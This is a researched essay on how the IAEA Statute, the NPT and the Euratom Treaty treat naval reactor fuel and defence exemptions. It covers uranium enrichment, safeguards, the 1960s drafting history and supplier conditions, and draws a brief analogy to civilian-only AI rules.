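# Naval propulsion and defence exemptions in nuclear law, and what they imply for civilian-only AI rules

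## Enriched uranium, submarine reactors and safeguards

Naval nuclear propulsion uses a reactor to drive a ship, nearly always a warship. It is a military but non-explosive use of nuclear energy, so it fits awkwardly into a body of law that developed around the difference between power stations and bombs. Three treaties matter most. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, dates from 1956. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and all but five of its parties have renounced nuclear weapons under it. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 created a common nuclear market in Europe, with its own inspectors. Each treaty draws the line between allowed and forbidden uses in a different place, and each treats submarine fuel differently.

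### Enrichment

Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% of it is U-238 and only about 0.7% is U-235. U-235 splits easily when a neutron hits it, releasing energy and more neutrons. Most reactors need a higher share of U-235 than natural uranium contains, and bombs need a far higher one. Enrichment raises that share. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines uranium with at least 20% U-235 as highly enriched (HEU) and enriched uranium with less as low-enriched (LEU). Power stations typically use fuel of up to 5%, and weapons-grade material is above 90%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s a primer on uranium enrichment, as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny*.

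Because the two isotopes are chemically the same, an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. It usually does this with centrifuges, which spin uranium in gas form so that the heavier U-238 drifts outward. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only a little, so operators chain many together, as the Belfer Center's *The Iran War* describes, passing the slightly enriched gas forward to the next machine and the slightly depleted gas back. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which account for the number of centrifuges, how long they run and the power of each.

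Most of this effort goes into the early stages. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are U-235. To reach 20%, a plant must strip away about 965 of the 993 atoms of U-238. To go from there to 90% it has to remove only about 27 more. Real plants lose some U-235 in their waste, and the work does not rise in strict proportion to the atoms removed, but the standard formula produces the same pattern. If a plant turns a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *W* of waste, with U-235 fractions *f*, *p* and *w*, then

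SWU = *P*·V(*p*) + *W*·V(*w*) − *F*·V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)].

The table applies the formula to a batch of uranium enriched to 90% and containing 25 kg of U-235, made from natural uranium and leaving waste that still holds 0.3% U-235.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium still in the process | Work done so far | Share of total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 0 | 0% |
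| 5% | 530 kg | 3,820 SWU | 71% |
| 20% | 126 kg | 4,850 SWU | 90% |
| 90% | 28 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

Most of the work in the fourth column comes early because the mass of uranium in the second column falls so quickly. The centrifuges start with six tonnes, but by 20% enrichment little more than a hundred kilograms remain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, also estimates that about 90% of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by that point. According to the *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), from the Centre for Science and Security Studies at King's College London, enriching uranium from 0.7% to 1% may take as much work as enriching it from 10% to 90%. Iran's stock of 60% uranium is an extreme case. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that it embodied about 55,330 SWU and would need only 564 more to reach 90%.

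The 20% line is a legal boundary, and nothing in the physics changes abruptly there. Fuel at 19.75% counts as LEU, yet producing it takes nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Fuel at 5% leaves more of that work to do, though less than the percentages suggest.

### Why a navy wants a reactor, and which fuel it chooses

Before reactors, submarines had diesel engines that needed air, so they had to stay at the surface or close enough to draw air through a snorkel tube, where an enemy could spot them. Fully submerged, they ran on batteries that went flat within hours. Newer non-nuclear systems carry stored oxygen and can keep a boat down for weeks, but only at very low speed, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which runs the US Navy's reactors. A reactor needs no oxygen, so a nuclear submarine can travel fast under water for as long as its food lasts. The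 American *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine, went to sea in 1955 and crossed beneath the Arctic ice in 1958. In 1960 the *Triton* went around the world submerged in 83 days.

A nuclear-powered submarine need not carry nuclear weapons. Ballistic missile submarines do, and their purpose is to survive a first strike and retaliate. Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines and launch conventional missiles, so a state could own one without acquiring nuclear weapons. No state without nuclear weapons had done so by 2023. Fayet and Lozier (2023), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, counted six states that had mastered the technology, all of them nuclear-armed.

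American and British submarines run on HEU enriched to more than 90% because their reactors have to be small, and a higher share of U-235 fits more energy into a given volume. The *Nautilus* needed new fuel after about two years. The core of a Virginia-class attack submarine should last the ship's planned 33 years, and the upcoming Columbia class of missile submarines is due to run for more than 40 years on one core. Rolls-Royce's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Plant* reports that the current British fleet can run for over 20 years without refuelling.

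The Office of Naval Reactors (2014) told the US Congress that using LEU would mean either refuelling submarines more often or building larger ones. Tom Shugart, once chief engineer of an American nuclear submarine, told Kenney and Williams, in *Inside the fight over alternative sub fuel*, that LEU means "basically less gas in the tank". At 20% enrichment, the most favourable case, a Virginia-class boat with a core of the present size would need three refuellings over its life, adding about $1 billion per ship, time in the shipyard and radiation exposure for workers. Keeping the long core life would instead require a reactor roughly three times the size and a larger hull to float it. The office judged a submarine core infeasible at 5%.

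France nevertheless runs its whole nuclear fleet on LEU. It began with HEU and changed over after closing its plant for weapons uranium in 1996. Its navy can now buy fuel on the civilian market, at about the same enrichment as power-station fuel, which Fayet and Lozier say cuts costs significantly. The reactor in its newest attack submarines uses uranium below 6% and needs new fuel about every ten years, according to *Australia should take another look at France's nuclear submarines*, an opinion piece on the Australian site Pearls and Irritations. French engineers put a hatch above the reactor compartment so that the boat can be refuelled during a long docking it needs anyway. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation knows of no reported effect on the French submarine force. The American figures could still be right, because the Office of Naval Reactors was pricing LEU for boats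 meant never to be opened, while the French designed theirs for regular opening. But the French fleet does show that a capable nuclear submarine can run without HEU, which makes HEU a preference, if a well-founded one.

Other navies disclose little about their fuel, so their enrichment levels are less certain. Fayet and Lozier estimate that most early Soviet reactors used uranium enriched to between 20% and 40%. Shea (2017), in *The Nonproliferation and Disarmament Challenges of Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, gives around 40% to 60% for Russia and India. Shea, who worked in IAEA safeguards for nearly 25 years, also lists China as using LEU, but relies on unofficial sources for this.

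States also differ in how they can get submarine fuel. The US Navy takes its HEU from dismantled warheads, and Fayet and Lozier estimate that American stocks will last fifty years and British ones eighty. A country with no warheads to dismantle must buy fuel or enrich uranium itself, and an enrichment plant that can make submarine fuel can in principle make bomb material.

### Safeguards and who applies them

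Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring by which an outside body checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to a forbidden use. They start with bookkeeping. The operator of a plant divides it into areas, records every quantity of uranium or plutonium that enters or leaves each one, and from time to time stops to measure what is physically there. The difference between the books and the measurement has a name, material unaccounted for:

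material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

In a plant that handles powder or gas, the measured amount of nuclear material almost never exactly matches the recorded amount, because instruments are imprecise and material clings to the pipes. Inspectors then judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. Accounting is easier at most reactors, because inspectors can count and identify individual fuel assemblies. The state sends its accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors check them against the plant's records, their own measurements and samples.

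Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so they leave equipment behind. A seal joins, for example, a container's lid to its body so that no one can open it without leaving a trace. Some seals are simple wire loops with unique markings, and others hold electronics that log each opening. Cameras monitor storage ponds and doorways. Neither seals nor cameras prove theft by themselves, so if a seal breaks, inspectors go back and measure the material again. Since the 1990s, after the discovery of secret nuclear work in some states under safeguards, the IAEA has also put more effort into looking for undeclared plants, partly by testing surfaces, soil and water for traces of nuclear material. The agency's stated aim is not certainty but credible assurance, and a risk of early detection high enough to deter.

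The IAEA judges how much missing material should cause alarm by the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which the making of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. A significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 contained in HEU or 75 kg contained in LEU, which is about 27 kg of uranium at 93% enrichment and 1,500 kg at 5%. Because the U-235 threshold rises from 25 kg to 75 kg below 20% enrichment, a significant quantity is 125 kg of uranium at exactly 20% but about 380 kg at 19.75%. The IAEA also estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn HEU metal into bomb parts, one to three months for HEU in used fuel and three to twelve months for LEU. Inspectors must come more often where the time is shorter.

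The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five parties that qualify are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state, which has promised not to make or acquire nuclear explosives and to accept safeguards on all material in its peaceful nuclear activities. It accepts those safeguards through a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA, modelled on the agency document INFCIRC/153. The five nuclear-weapon states voluntarily offer some civilian plants for inspection. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT, the IAEA safeguards only particular items under separate agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported.

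Every dispute over submarine fuel involves two IAEA bodies, the Secretariat and the Board of Governors. The Secretariat is the professional staff under Director General Rafael Grossi. Its work is largely technical: it plans and carries out inspections and draws the conclusions. The Board is made up of representatives of member states, who answer to their governments. It approves safeguards agreements and decides what to do when a state seems to have broken one.

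### Three places to draw the line

The strictest rule is in the IAEA's Statute, which requires the agency to ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance "to further any military purpose". According to CSSS, the agency first had the chance to use its safeguarding powers in 1959, when it supplied Canadian uranium for a Japanese research reactor. On a plain reading of the Statute, Japan could not have used that uranium in a submarine, even one with only conventional weapons.

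The NPT's ban on explosive use is looser than a civilian-only rule for navies, but stricter in one respect. It forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", so a government may not set off a nuclear charge even to dig a harbour, but it does not prohibit reactors in warships. A non-nuclear-weapon state that mines and enriches its own uranium may therefore use it to fuel an attack submarine, and paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 lets ordinary safeguards lapse while the fuel is in that use. The state must first tell the IAEA and make an arrangement with it, which matters because a comprehensive safeguards agreement treats removing material "for purposes unknown" as diversion, just like removing it for a bomb. Suppliers can add stricter terms. Shea notes that Canada and Australia sell uranium on condition that it serves no military purpose, so a country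 may be free to use only some of its uranium in submarines.

Euratom's inspectors check that nuclear materials "are not diverted from their intended uses as declared by the users". A company that declares a batch of LEU as power-station fuel breaks this rule if the batch ends up in a naval reactor, but would not have broken it by declaring naval use from the start. In practice, inspectors do not follow submarine fuel at all once it is in military hands, such as the French navy's, because a separate defence exclusion exempts it from inspection.

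People who propose that several states share one very capable question-answering AI system for civilian purposes only face the same choice about where to draw the line. They could refuse every military question, refuse only questions about a short list of weapons, or check only that users use the answers as they said they would.

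## From "any military purpose" to "nuclear explosive devices", 1953–1968

The strictest of the three rules came first. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to a new international agency for use in power stations, medicine and farming. This scheme, Atoms for Peace, was more modest than the American Baruch Plan of 1946, which had failed. The Baruch Plan would have given an international authority ownership or management of every atomic activity that might endanger world security (Shaker 1980, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Eisenhower asked no government to give up its own plants. Governments that took material from the agency would promise to use it peacefully, so the ban on military use began as a condition of receiving that material.

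### What the Statute binds

Governments approved the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. Article II bans furthering "any military purpose", which covers engines as well as bombs. The ban applies to what the agency itself provides and to any assistance given "at its request or under its supervision or control".

Article III.A.5 gives the agency its power to apply safeguards, and there the phrase has a shorter reach. The text of the IAEA Statute covers three situations:

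- The agency has supplied or arranged something itself. It must then design safeguards to ensure that nobody uses this help to further any military purpose.
- Two or more governments have made a nuclear deal with each other, and they ask the agency to apply safeguards to it.
- One government asks the agency to apply safeguards to any of its own nuclear activities.

The clause specifies what safeguards must prevent only where the agency is the supplier. The part after the semicolon, which covers safeguards that governments request, doesn't specify this, so those governments can decide it. If one country sells another a reactor on the sole condition that the buyer makes no explosives, the agency may police only that condition.

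The Statute's military ban could be read to cover everything the agency inspects, since anything under inspection is arguably "under its supervision or control". Negotiators raised this point when they drafted the NPT's model safeguards agreement in the early 1970s. According to John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, the agency's Director General advised them that the Statute let the agency apply safeguards aimed only at nuclear explosives (*IAEA Safeguards, the Naval "Loophole" and the AUKUS Proposal*, 2021).

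The distinction would have mattered little if the agency had become the world's main supplier of nuclear material, as Eisenhower hoped. But governments mostly traded directly with each other, so safeguards developed in the two situations for which the Statute does not specify a purpose for them. The NPT also relies on safeguards of this kind.

The agency may supply information as well as materials and equipment, so on paper a reactor calculation that it passed to a government carried the same restriction as a fuel rod. This is about as close as nuclear law of the 1950s came to a civilian-only rule for advice, and it too applied only to what the agency itself had supplied or arranged.

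### The American draft of 1964

The phrase "any military purpose" nearly entered the non-proliferation treaty. In August 1964, two months before China's first nuclear test, U.S. officials circulated the State Department's *Draft Position Paper* on a treaty they hoped to negotiate with Moscow. They judged that Israel, India, Sweden, Japan and West Germany could already act on a decision to build a bomb. Under their draft text, states without nuclear weapons would renounce the manufacture and control of such weapons and accept international safeguards "on all their nuclear activities", to assure that none of these furthered "any military purpose".

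Under that wording, a non-nuclear-weapon state would have had trouble running a submarine reactor. Inspectors could have claimed access to the reactor because it was a nuclear activity, and would have had to object to its military use. The safeguards clause was thus oddly broader than the promise it was supposed to verify, which covered only weapons.

The officials probably did not mean this. The main text of the same paper describes the safeguards as applying to "peaceful nuclear activities", and elsewhere as preventing diversion "from peaceful to military purposes". They seem to have treated the three descriptions as interchangeable. They were worried about the plutonium that the world's growing number of power reactors would soon produce by the tonne, and the descriptions are equivalent except for a reactor that is military from the start. Washington also did not consider safeguards essential,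 and the paper advised accepting a treaty without them if the Soviet Union refused. The draft that the United States put forward in Geneva in August 1965 referred only to peaceful nuclear activities.

While military reactors dropped out of the ban, peaceful nuclear explosives were added to it. The 1964 draft banned "nuclear weapons", and the final treaty bans "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Engineers in the 1960s hoped to dig canals and free natural gas with nuclear charges, but a charge for digging is physically a bomb. Brazil strongly opposed the addition. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records Brazil's complaint that the treaty was an "affront to … sovereignty" and would keep the country from developing peaceful explosives.

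### How Articles I, II and III fit together

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Its first three articles, set side by side, show where a military reactor falls.

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires | What follows for a submarine reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | Never transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices to anyone, or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them | They may supply one |
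| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Never receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons or devices | They may buy or build one |
| III.1 | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Accept safeguards on all nuclear material "in all peaceful nuclear activities" | A warship's reactor is not a peaceful activity, so the duty does not extend to it |
| III.2 | All parties | Supply nuclear material, or equipment made for processing it, to non-nuclear-weapon states "for peaceful purposes" only under safeguards | On a literal reading, supply for a warship needs no safeguards |

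The gap exists because the NPT draws two different lines. Articles I and II separate explosive from non-explosive uses, while Article III separates peaceful from non-peaceful ones. A power station is non-explosive and peaceful, so a non-nuclear-weapon state may have one and inspectors may see it. A bomb is explosive, so no such state may have one. A submarine reactor is non-explosive but also non-peaceful, so the state may have one without inspection. The treaty could have closed the gap by using either line throughout. A ban on all military uses would have forbidden the reactor, and safeguards on all nuclear material would have let inspectors in.

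Article III.1 also limits the purpose of its safeguards to preventing diversion "from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". This clause omits the Statute's broader wording entirely. If an inspector finds that uranium has left a power station for a naval shipyard, the state must account for it, but the transfer is not the diversion that this clause was written to prevent.

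Carlson thinks a literal reading of Article III.2 cannot be right because it would let one state ship weapons-grade uranium to another with no oversight, so long as both called the purpose military, and that would defeat the treaty's object. International law requires a reader to interpret a treaty's words in light of its object and purpose, so the argument has force against secret or unsupervised supply. It has less force against nuclear-powered submarines, which Carlson accepts the treaty allows. He thinks the exemption from inspection reflects a wish to protect military secrets, such as the design of the fuel and how far a boat can travel between refuellings.

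The NPT does not explicitly permit naval reactors. In 2022 the IAEA's Director General reported that the right to use nuclear material for non-explosive military purposes "is inferred from the NPT". Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official who has written about naval reactors since 1987, objected in *IAEA Safeguards* (2022) that only the treaty's parties may draw such an inference. China now also disputes with Australia and its allies how the treaty applies to submarines.

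### The bargaining of 1967

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva, with Article III left blank because they could not agree on safeguards. The main obstacle was that several of America's allies belonged to Euratom, which already had its own inspectors and had adopted different rules for military materials a decade earlier.

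According to an internal American history of the talks, declassified by the U.S. State Department (2018), the Soviet delegation wanted safeguards on nuclear "activities", because that would bring whole plants under inspection. The Americans wanted them on "source or special fissionable materials" (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium), because bombs are made from these. On 26 August the chief American negotiator, William Foster, combined the two and asked whether Moscow would accept "all source or special fissionable materials in all peaceful nuclear activities". On 1 September the Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, replied with a full draft of the article, which contained a sentence almost identical to the one now in the treaty.

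The sentence that leaves submarine reactors outside inspection got its wording from a compromise on a different question, whether inspectors should follow the material or the buildings, and nobody in that exchange disputed the word "peaceful".

When the allies met on 13 September, they objected to much of the Soviet draft. West Germany's ambassador complained that it covered facilities as well as materials and gave no clear role to Euratom. Italy's ambassador called it discriminatory and wanted a transition of five years, not two. The Dutch said they would sign if they got a public understanding about Euratom, changes to a phrase about a state's activities abroad, an answer on materials and facilities, and a clearer right for Euratom to negotiate. In this account of late August and the first half of September, no government mentions ships, submarines or any other military use of reactors.

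The public complaints were similar. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, the non-nuclear states worried that inspections might become a cover for industrial espionage, that the nuclear powers' civil plants would escape inspection, and that the agency would not treat Euratom's safeguards as equal to its own.

On 11 September George Bunn, a lawyer on the American delegation, told two Soviet diplomats that Article III could only set out general principles, with the exact terms of safeguards to follow in talks with the IAEA. They agreed, which helps to explain why so much stayed open. Negotiators could leave any awkward questions about material in military use for those talks, and did so until they drafted the model agreement in 1970–72.

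### Who wanted the exemption

Accounts differ on who raised naval propulsion. Rauf (2025), writing for the news agency IDN, says Italy and Germany were the main states to intervene in 1967–68 over the restriction of safeguards to peaceful activities, but cites no document for this. Three years earlier, Rauf had been more cautious, writing that "a reliable record must be found" to support the claim that naval propulsion was part of the negotiations at all.

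Moltz (1998), in *Closing the NPT Loophole on Exports of Naval Propulsion Reactors*, names a different pair, Italy and the Netherlands, which "insisted on their right to develop nuclear propulsion". This version has better support. Its sources are a 1998 telephone conversation with George Bunn, the lawyer who had negotiated with the Soviet diplomats, and the official history of the IAEA by David Fischer, a former senior official there, who records that the Dutch were interested in submarines in particular. Both men, however, were describing events from about thirty years earlier. Carlson also says that the wording was included at the request of states that wanted to keep the option of nuclear submarines, but does not name them.

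Italy appears in both lists, a participant's account supports including the Netherlands, and Rauf is the only source for Germany. Germany was certainly interested in nuclear ships. It built the *Otto Hahn*, a nuclear-powered merchant vessel, and Japan built one called the *Mutsu*. But merchant ships are a peaceful use, so a government that wanted only those needed no exemption for military ships. Rauf understands that IAEA inspectors visited both vessels. This also weakens Moltz's suggestion that the drafters intended a "commercial loophole", because commercial ships could have operated under Article III with inspectors on board, and only warships benefit from the word "peaceful".

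The standard histories do not settle the matter. Shaker was on the Egyptian delegation in Geneva during the negotiations. The detailed headings in his discussion of Articles I and II cover topics from nuclear weapons and other explosive devices to planning within NATO, and he gives peaceful explosions their own chapter, but no heading mentions propulsion. Rauf found that Shaker's three volumes as a whole offer "little insight" into military uses other than explosives. The treaty's negotiating record used to be in the UN library in Geneva, but it seemed to have been misplaced when Rauf last looked for it.

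The nuclear-weapon states and the IAEA also had reasons to leave the subject alone. According to Moltz, Britain feared that a restriction on trade in naval reactors would cut it off from the American technology and fuel on which its submarines depended. The nuclear-weapon states did not want rules on "non-explosive military uses" that might one day bring inspectors into their own naval fuel plants. The IAEA saw no prospect of reliable access to military sites and did not want the job of inspecting them. Only the few states that wanted submarines had a reason to raise the subject, and the treaty's silence gave them what they wanted.

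### Choice or oversight

The case that the drafters deliberately left military reactors outside the ban rests first on their choice of words. The phrase "any military purpose" was in the IAEA's Statute, American law and the American draft of 1964, and all the negotiators knew it, but the treaty uses a narrower one. The drafters also added "other nuclear explosive devices" so that a state could not claim its bomb was a tool for excavation, but they added no similar wording to cover reactors.

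Negotiators also accepted silence as a technique. According to Timerbaev's *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, went to New York in the autumn of 1966 with instructions that the treaty should name only the actions it banned. Both sides could then avoid mentioning NATO's consultations on nuclear planning, which Moscow could not openly accept and Washington would not give up. In April 1967 the United States likewise told its allies, in written answers that Alberque (2017) reprints, that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, not with what it permitted. Moltz applies this reasoning to submarines, which he says became "legal by omission". An express exemption for the nuclear powers' own fleets would have added another privilege to a treaty that others already found unfair. Fischer similarly recalls that people generally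 recognised "a serious loophole" at the time.

The opposite case rests on how little the negotiators did with the issue. Carlson agrees that some states asked for the wording but concludes that the issues "weren't thought through at the time", which left the text general. The treaty does not define "peaceful" or specify when material stops being in a peaceful activity, who must be told, or what happens when a submarine's spent fuel comes ashore. A drafter who had worked through a single submarine's life would have met all of these questions. Thielmann (2012) suggests in *Submarine Nuclear Reactors* that nobody did so because only nuclear-weapon states had such vessels then and the loophole looked theoretical.

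In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty "void of any loop-holes", and Gromyko's instructions repeated the demand. But the loophole that concerned Moscow was NATO's planned multilateral force, a fleet with multinational crews and nuclear missiles, which might have given West Germany a share in the control of nuclear weapons. The diplomats spent years on the weapons these ships would carry and, as far as the surviving accounts show, very little time on their propulsion.

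These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. There is fairly good evidence, mostly from recollections, that a few governments deliberately kept military reactors lawful. There is no comparable evidence that anyone planned the lack of inspection that came with this. Fischer's "generally recognized" is the strongest testimony that the gap was not an oversight, but recognising the gap does not mean planning for its use. Most probably the negotiators knew that the gap existed, thought it unlikely to matter soon, and preferred finishing the treaty to closing the gap.

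### Suppliers keep the wider rule

The old phrase survived outside the treaty, in the terms on which governments sell nuclear goods. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs American nuclear trade, requires a foreign government to guarantee that it will not use what it receives for nuclear explosives "or for any other military purpose". Congress rewrote the section in 1978 and extended the guarantee to material that the buyer produces with American equipment, such as plutonium from an American reactor. A buyer that fuels a submarine with American-supplied uranium therefore breaks this guarantee, even if the NPT allows it.

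The Act makes an exception for allies. Section 91 lets the president approve military nuclear cooperation, including the transfer of a reactor for military use, and such agreements are exempt from the guarantee. Britain bought its first submarine reactor from the United States under an agreement of this kind, signed in 1958. American law therefore bars ordinary customers from any military use but allows it for chosen partners. The NPT, by contrast, gives every party the same permission.

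Australia, a major uranium exporter, adopted a policy in 1977 of selling uranium only to countries that have signed an agreement with it. Those agreements exclude military uses as well as explosives. Its 2006 agreement with China counts naval propulsion as a military purpose, but not electricity that a military base draws from the civil grid or isotopes used for diagnosis in a military hospital. The 2007 American agreement with India has much the same exceptions. Even a flat ban on military use thus needed exceptions, because military bases share the grid with civilians and military hospitals provide ordinary medical care.

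China has nuclear submarines, so the condition has to work inside a country with a military nuclear programme. Once a plant mixes uranium from several countries, nobody can pick out the Australian atoms, so officials track an obligation on a quantity of uranium instead. If 40% of the uranium that enters an enrichment plant is Australian, then 40% of the product counts as Australian and must stay in civil use. Some atoms mined in Australia could still end up in a warship, but an equal quantity from elsewhere would have to stay in civil use in their place. The rule therefore controls the amount of uranium available to the military, which is what matters to a supplier that does not want to add to that amount.

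The IAEA also applies the strict rule to its own technical assistance, which receiving governments must agree not to use for nuclear weapons or to further any military purpose. Suppliers that imposed such terms had reason to ask how the NPT's looser rule would work in practice. Australia, a uranium seller, asked the IAEA about this in 1978, decades before it planned any nuclear submarines of its own.

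## Euratom and materials for defence, 1957 to today

The Euratom rules that hindered the 1967 talks were ten years old. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the Euratom Treaty in Rome in March 1957, on the same day as the treaty founding the European Economic Community, the forerunner of today's EU. The six governments wanted to build a nuclear industry together, and safeguards let each trust what the others' companies did with the fuel.

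Euratom differs from the IAEA partly in whom it binds. The IAEA makes agreements with governments, which then deal with their own companies. Euratom law applies to companies directly, and its inspectors work for the European Commission. The current rules, *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), cover "any person or undertaking" that runs an installation using nuclear material. Under Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty, the Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules with anything from a warning to the removal of its nuclear material. The Commission also has the right to inspect civil plants in France, while the IAEA may do so only because France offered them for inspection.

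The two bodies also apply different tests. The IAEA checks whether material has been diverted to explosives, while Euratom checks whether it has been used as declared. A government that declares uranium for warheads and then makes warheads with it therefore passes Euratom's test. The *Text of the Treaty* lists Euratom's check among the Community's tasks, and Article 77 requires the Commission to carry it out.

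### Why the Six did not forbid military use

A Euratom for peaceful uses only was a serious possibility. Its best-known advocate was Jean Monnet, the French official who had run the European Coal and Steel Community. He strongly preferred Euratom to the Economic Community, according to Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration*. In January 1956 Monnet's Action Committee, which brought together political parties and trade unions from the six countries, called for a nuclear community with exclusively peaceful aims. Five of the six would have given up very little by agreeing. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its territory, Italy's 1947 peace treaty ruled them out, and Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were not planning any.

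France was the exception. Its officials had been preparing the means to make a bomb since late 1954, though no government had formally decided to build one. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in early 1956, at first leaned towards Monnet's view, but the armed forces and many deputies in the National Assembly refused to give up the option for the sake of a European project. Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the negotiations, sought a compromise in a moratorium of a few years. Even that would have had little effect on France, because its engineers would not be ready for a test much before 1960. In July 1956 Mollet assured the Assembly that Euratom would not stop France from making nuclear weapons. The treaty contains neither a ban nor a moratorium, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960.

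That left the question of how far inspectors could follow material on its way to the French military. The West Germans wanted equal treatment, and did not want Euratom to inspect German plants closely while French plants could avoid inspection by citing defence. Article 84 is a compromise. Inspectors may not treat material differently because of its intended use, so French uranium meant for a weapon faces the same checks as German uranium meant for a power station, but only until the military work on it begins.

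Britain, already a nuclear power, stayed out of Euratom at first. *A politically-tinted rationality* (2006), a history of Britain's attitude to Euratom between 1955 and 1963, identifies the protection of military activities as one of Britain's most important concerns. When Britain joined in 1973, it accepted the 1957 wording, which still applies today. Wolf argues that governments have never amended the treaty in substance because they disagree so strongly about nuclear energy.

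### One batch of uranium

The last paragraph of Article 84 in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) exempts materials intended for defence from safeguards while they are "in the course of being specially processed for this purpose". The exemption also applies after processing if the state keeps the materials in a military establishment "in accordance with an operational plan".

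Suppose a French company enriches natural uranium to 5% for the navy's submarine reactors. Long before the uranium arrives, the company describes its plant to the Commission. It records what comes in and goes out, and inspectors can visit to check the records. The company owns the natural uranium in the ordinary way. Once enriched, the uranium becomes what the treaty calls special fissile material, which Article 86 makes the property of the Community, provided that it is subject to safeguards. This changes little for the company in practice, because Article 87 gives it an unlimited right to use and consume the material it holds.

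The company now declares that the batch is for submarines. The uranium is then "intended to meet defence requirements", but under Article 84 it stays under safeguards until a factory starts turning it into naval fuel. Community ownership ends at the same point, because Article 86 covers only materials subject to safeguards. The Commission has no say in this under Article 84, whereas a state that uses paragraph 14 must first make an arrangement with the IAEA.

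| Stage | Do Euratom safeguards apply? | Who owns the uranium? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium reaches the plant | Yes | The company |
| The plant enriches it to 5% | Yes | The Community |
| The company holds it for the navy | Yes | The Community |
| A factory makes it into naval fuel | No | The French state or its contractor |
| The navy stores the fuel or runs a reactor on it | No | The French state |
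| The navy keeps the spent fuel in its own store | No | The French state |
| The navy sends the spent fuel to a civil reprocessing plant | Yes | The Community |

The treaty does not define special processing, so its starting point is less clear than the table suggests. Enrichment to 5% can hardly count, since power stations use the same product. Enrichment to 93% for a warhead arguably does, in which case the material leaves safeguards while still inside the enrichment plant. Article 84, read literally, excludes finished fuel only if it is in a military establishment under an operational plan, so naval fuel waiting in a contractor's warehouse might come back under safeguards for a few weeks. A submarine presumably counts as a military establishment, though the phrase fits a naval base better.

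No article deals with the return of spent fuel, so the last row of the table is inferred from the rule that the exclusion lasts only while its conditions hold. Spent fuel in a civil plant is neither in special processing for defence nor in a military establishment, so ordinary safeguards should apply again to the fuel and to the plutonium that formed in the reactor. But the navy decides whether the fuel ever goes to a civil plant. The Commission would know how much uranium had left its accounts but could not check how much of it remained.

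### The Court and the safeguards chapter, 1978

The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the final interpreter of the treaty, considered the scope of these articles in Ruling 1/78 of 14 November 1978. Governments were negotiating a convention, under the IAEA, on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and Belgium asked the Court whether the member states could join it without the Community. The Court answered that they could not, because part of the convention fell within the Community's own powers. It relied on the safeguards chapter and on the Community's ownership of special fissile material. A thief diverts uranium from its declared use just as a dishonest operator does, so the duty to prevent diversion also covers guarding the material.

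The ruling thus extended the Community's powers from bookkeeping towards physical protection. In December, a British minister, John Tomlinson, told the House of Commons that the planned convention covered only material and plants for peaceful purposes, according to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record. Eight months after the ruling, an MP asked how it affected the ownership of fissile materials and the defence of nuclear establishments. The energy secretary, David Howell, replied that the issues were complex and that the government was still considering them, according to Hansard (1979). The ruling did not settle how the treaty applied to military reactors, because the convention did not cover them.

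### The reactor at Greenwich

That question did not reach a judgment until the 2000s, in a case about waste. The treaty's health chapter, which is separate from its safeguards chapter, does not mention defence. Article 37, in the health chapter, requires each member state to give the Commission data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that the Commission can judge whether the plan might contaminate another member state. People in French Polynesia had tried to use the same chapter against France's nuclear tests in 1995, but a judge in Luxembourg turned them away because they lacked standing.

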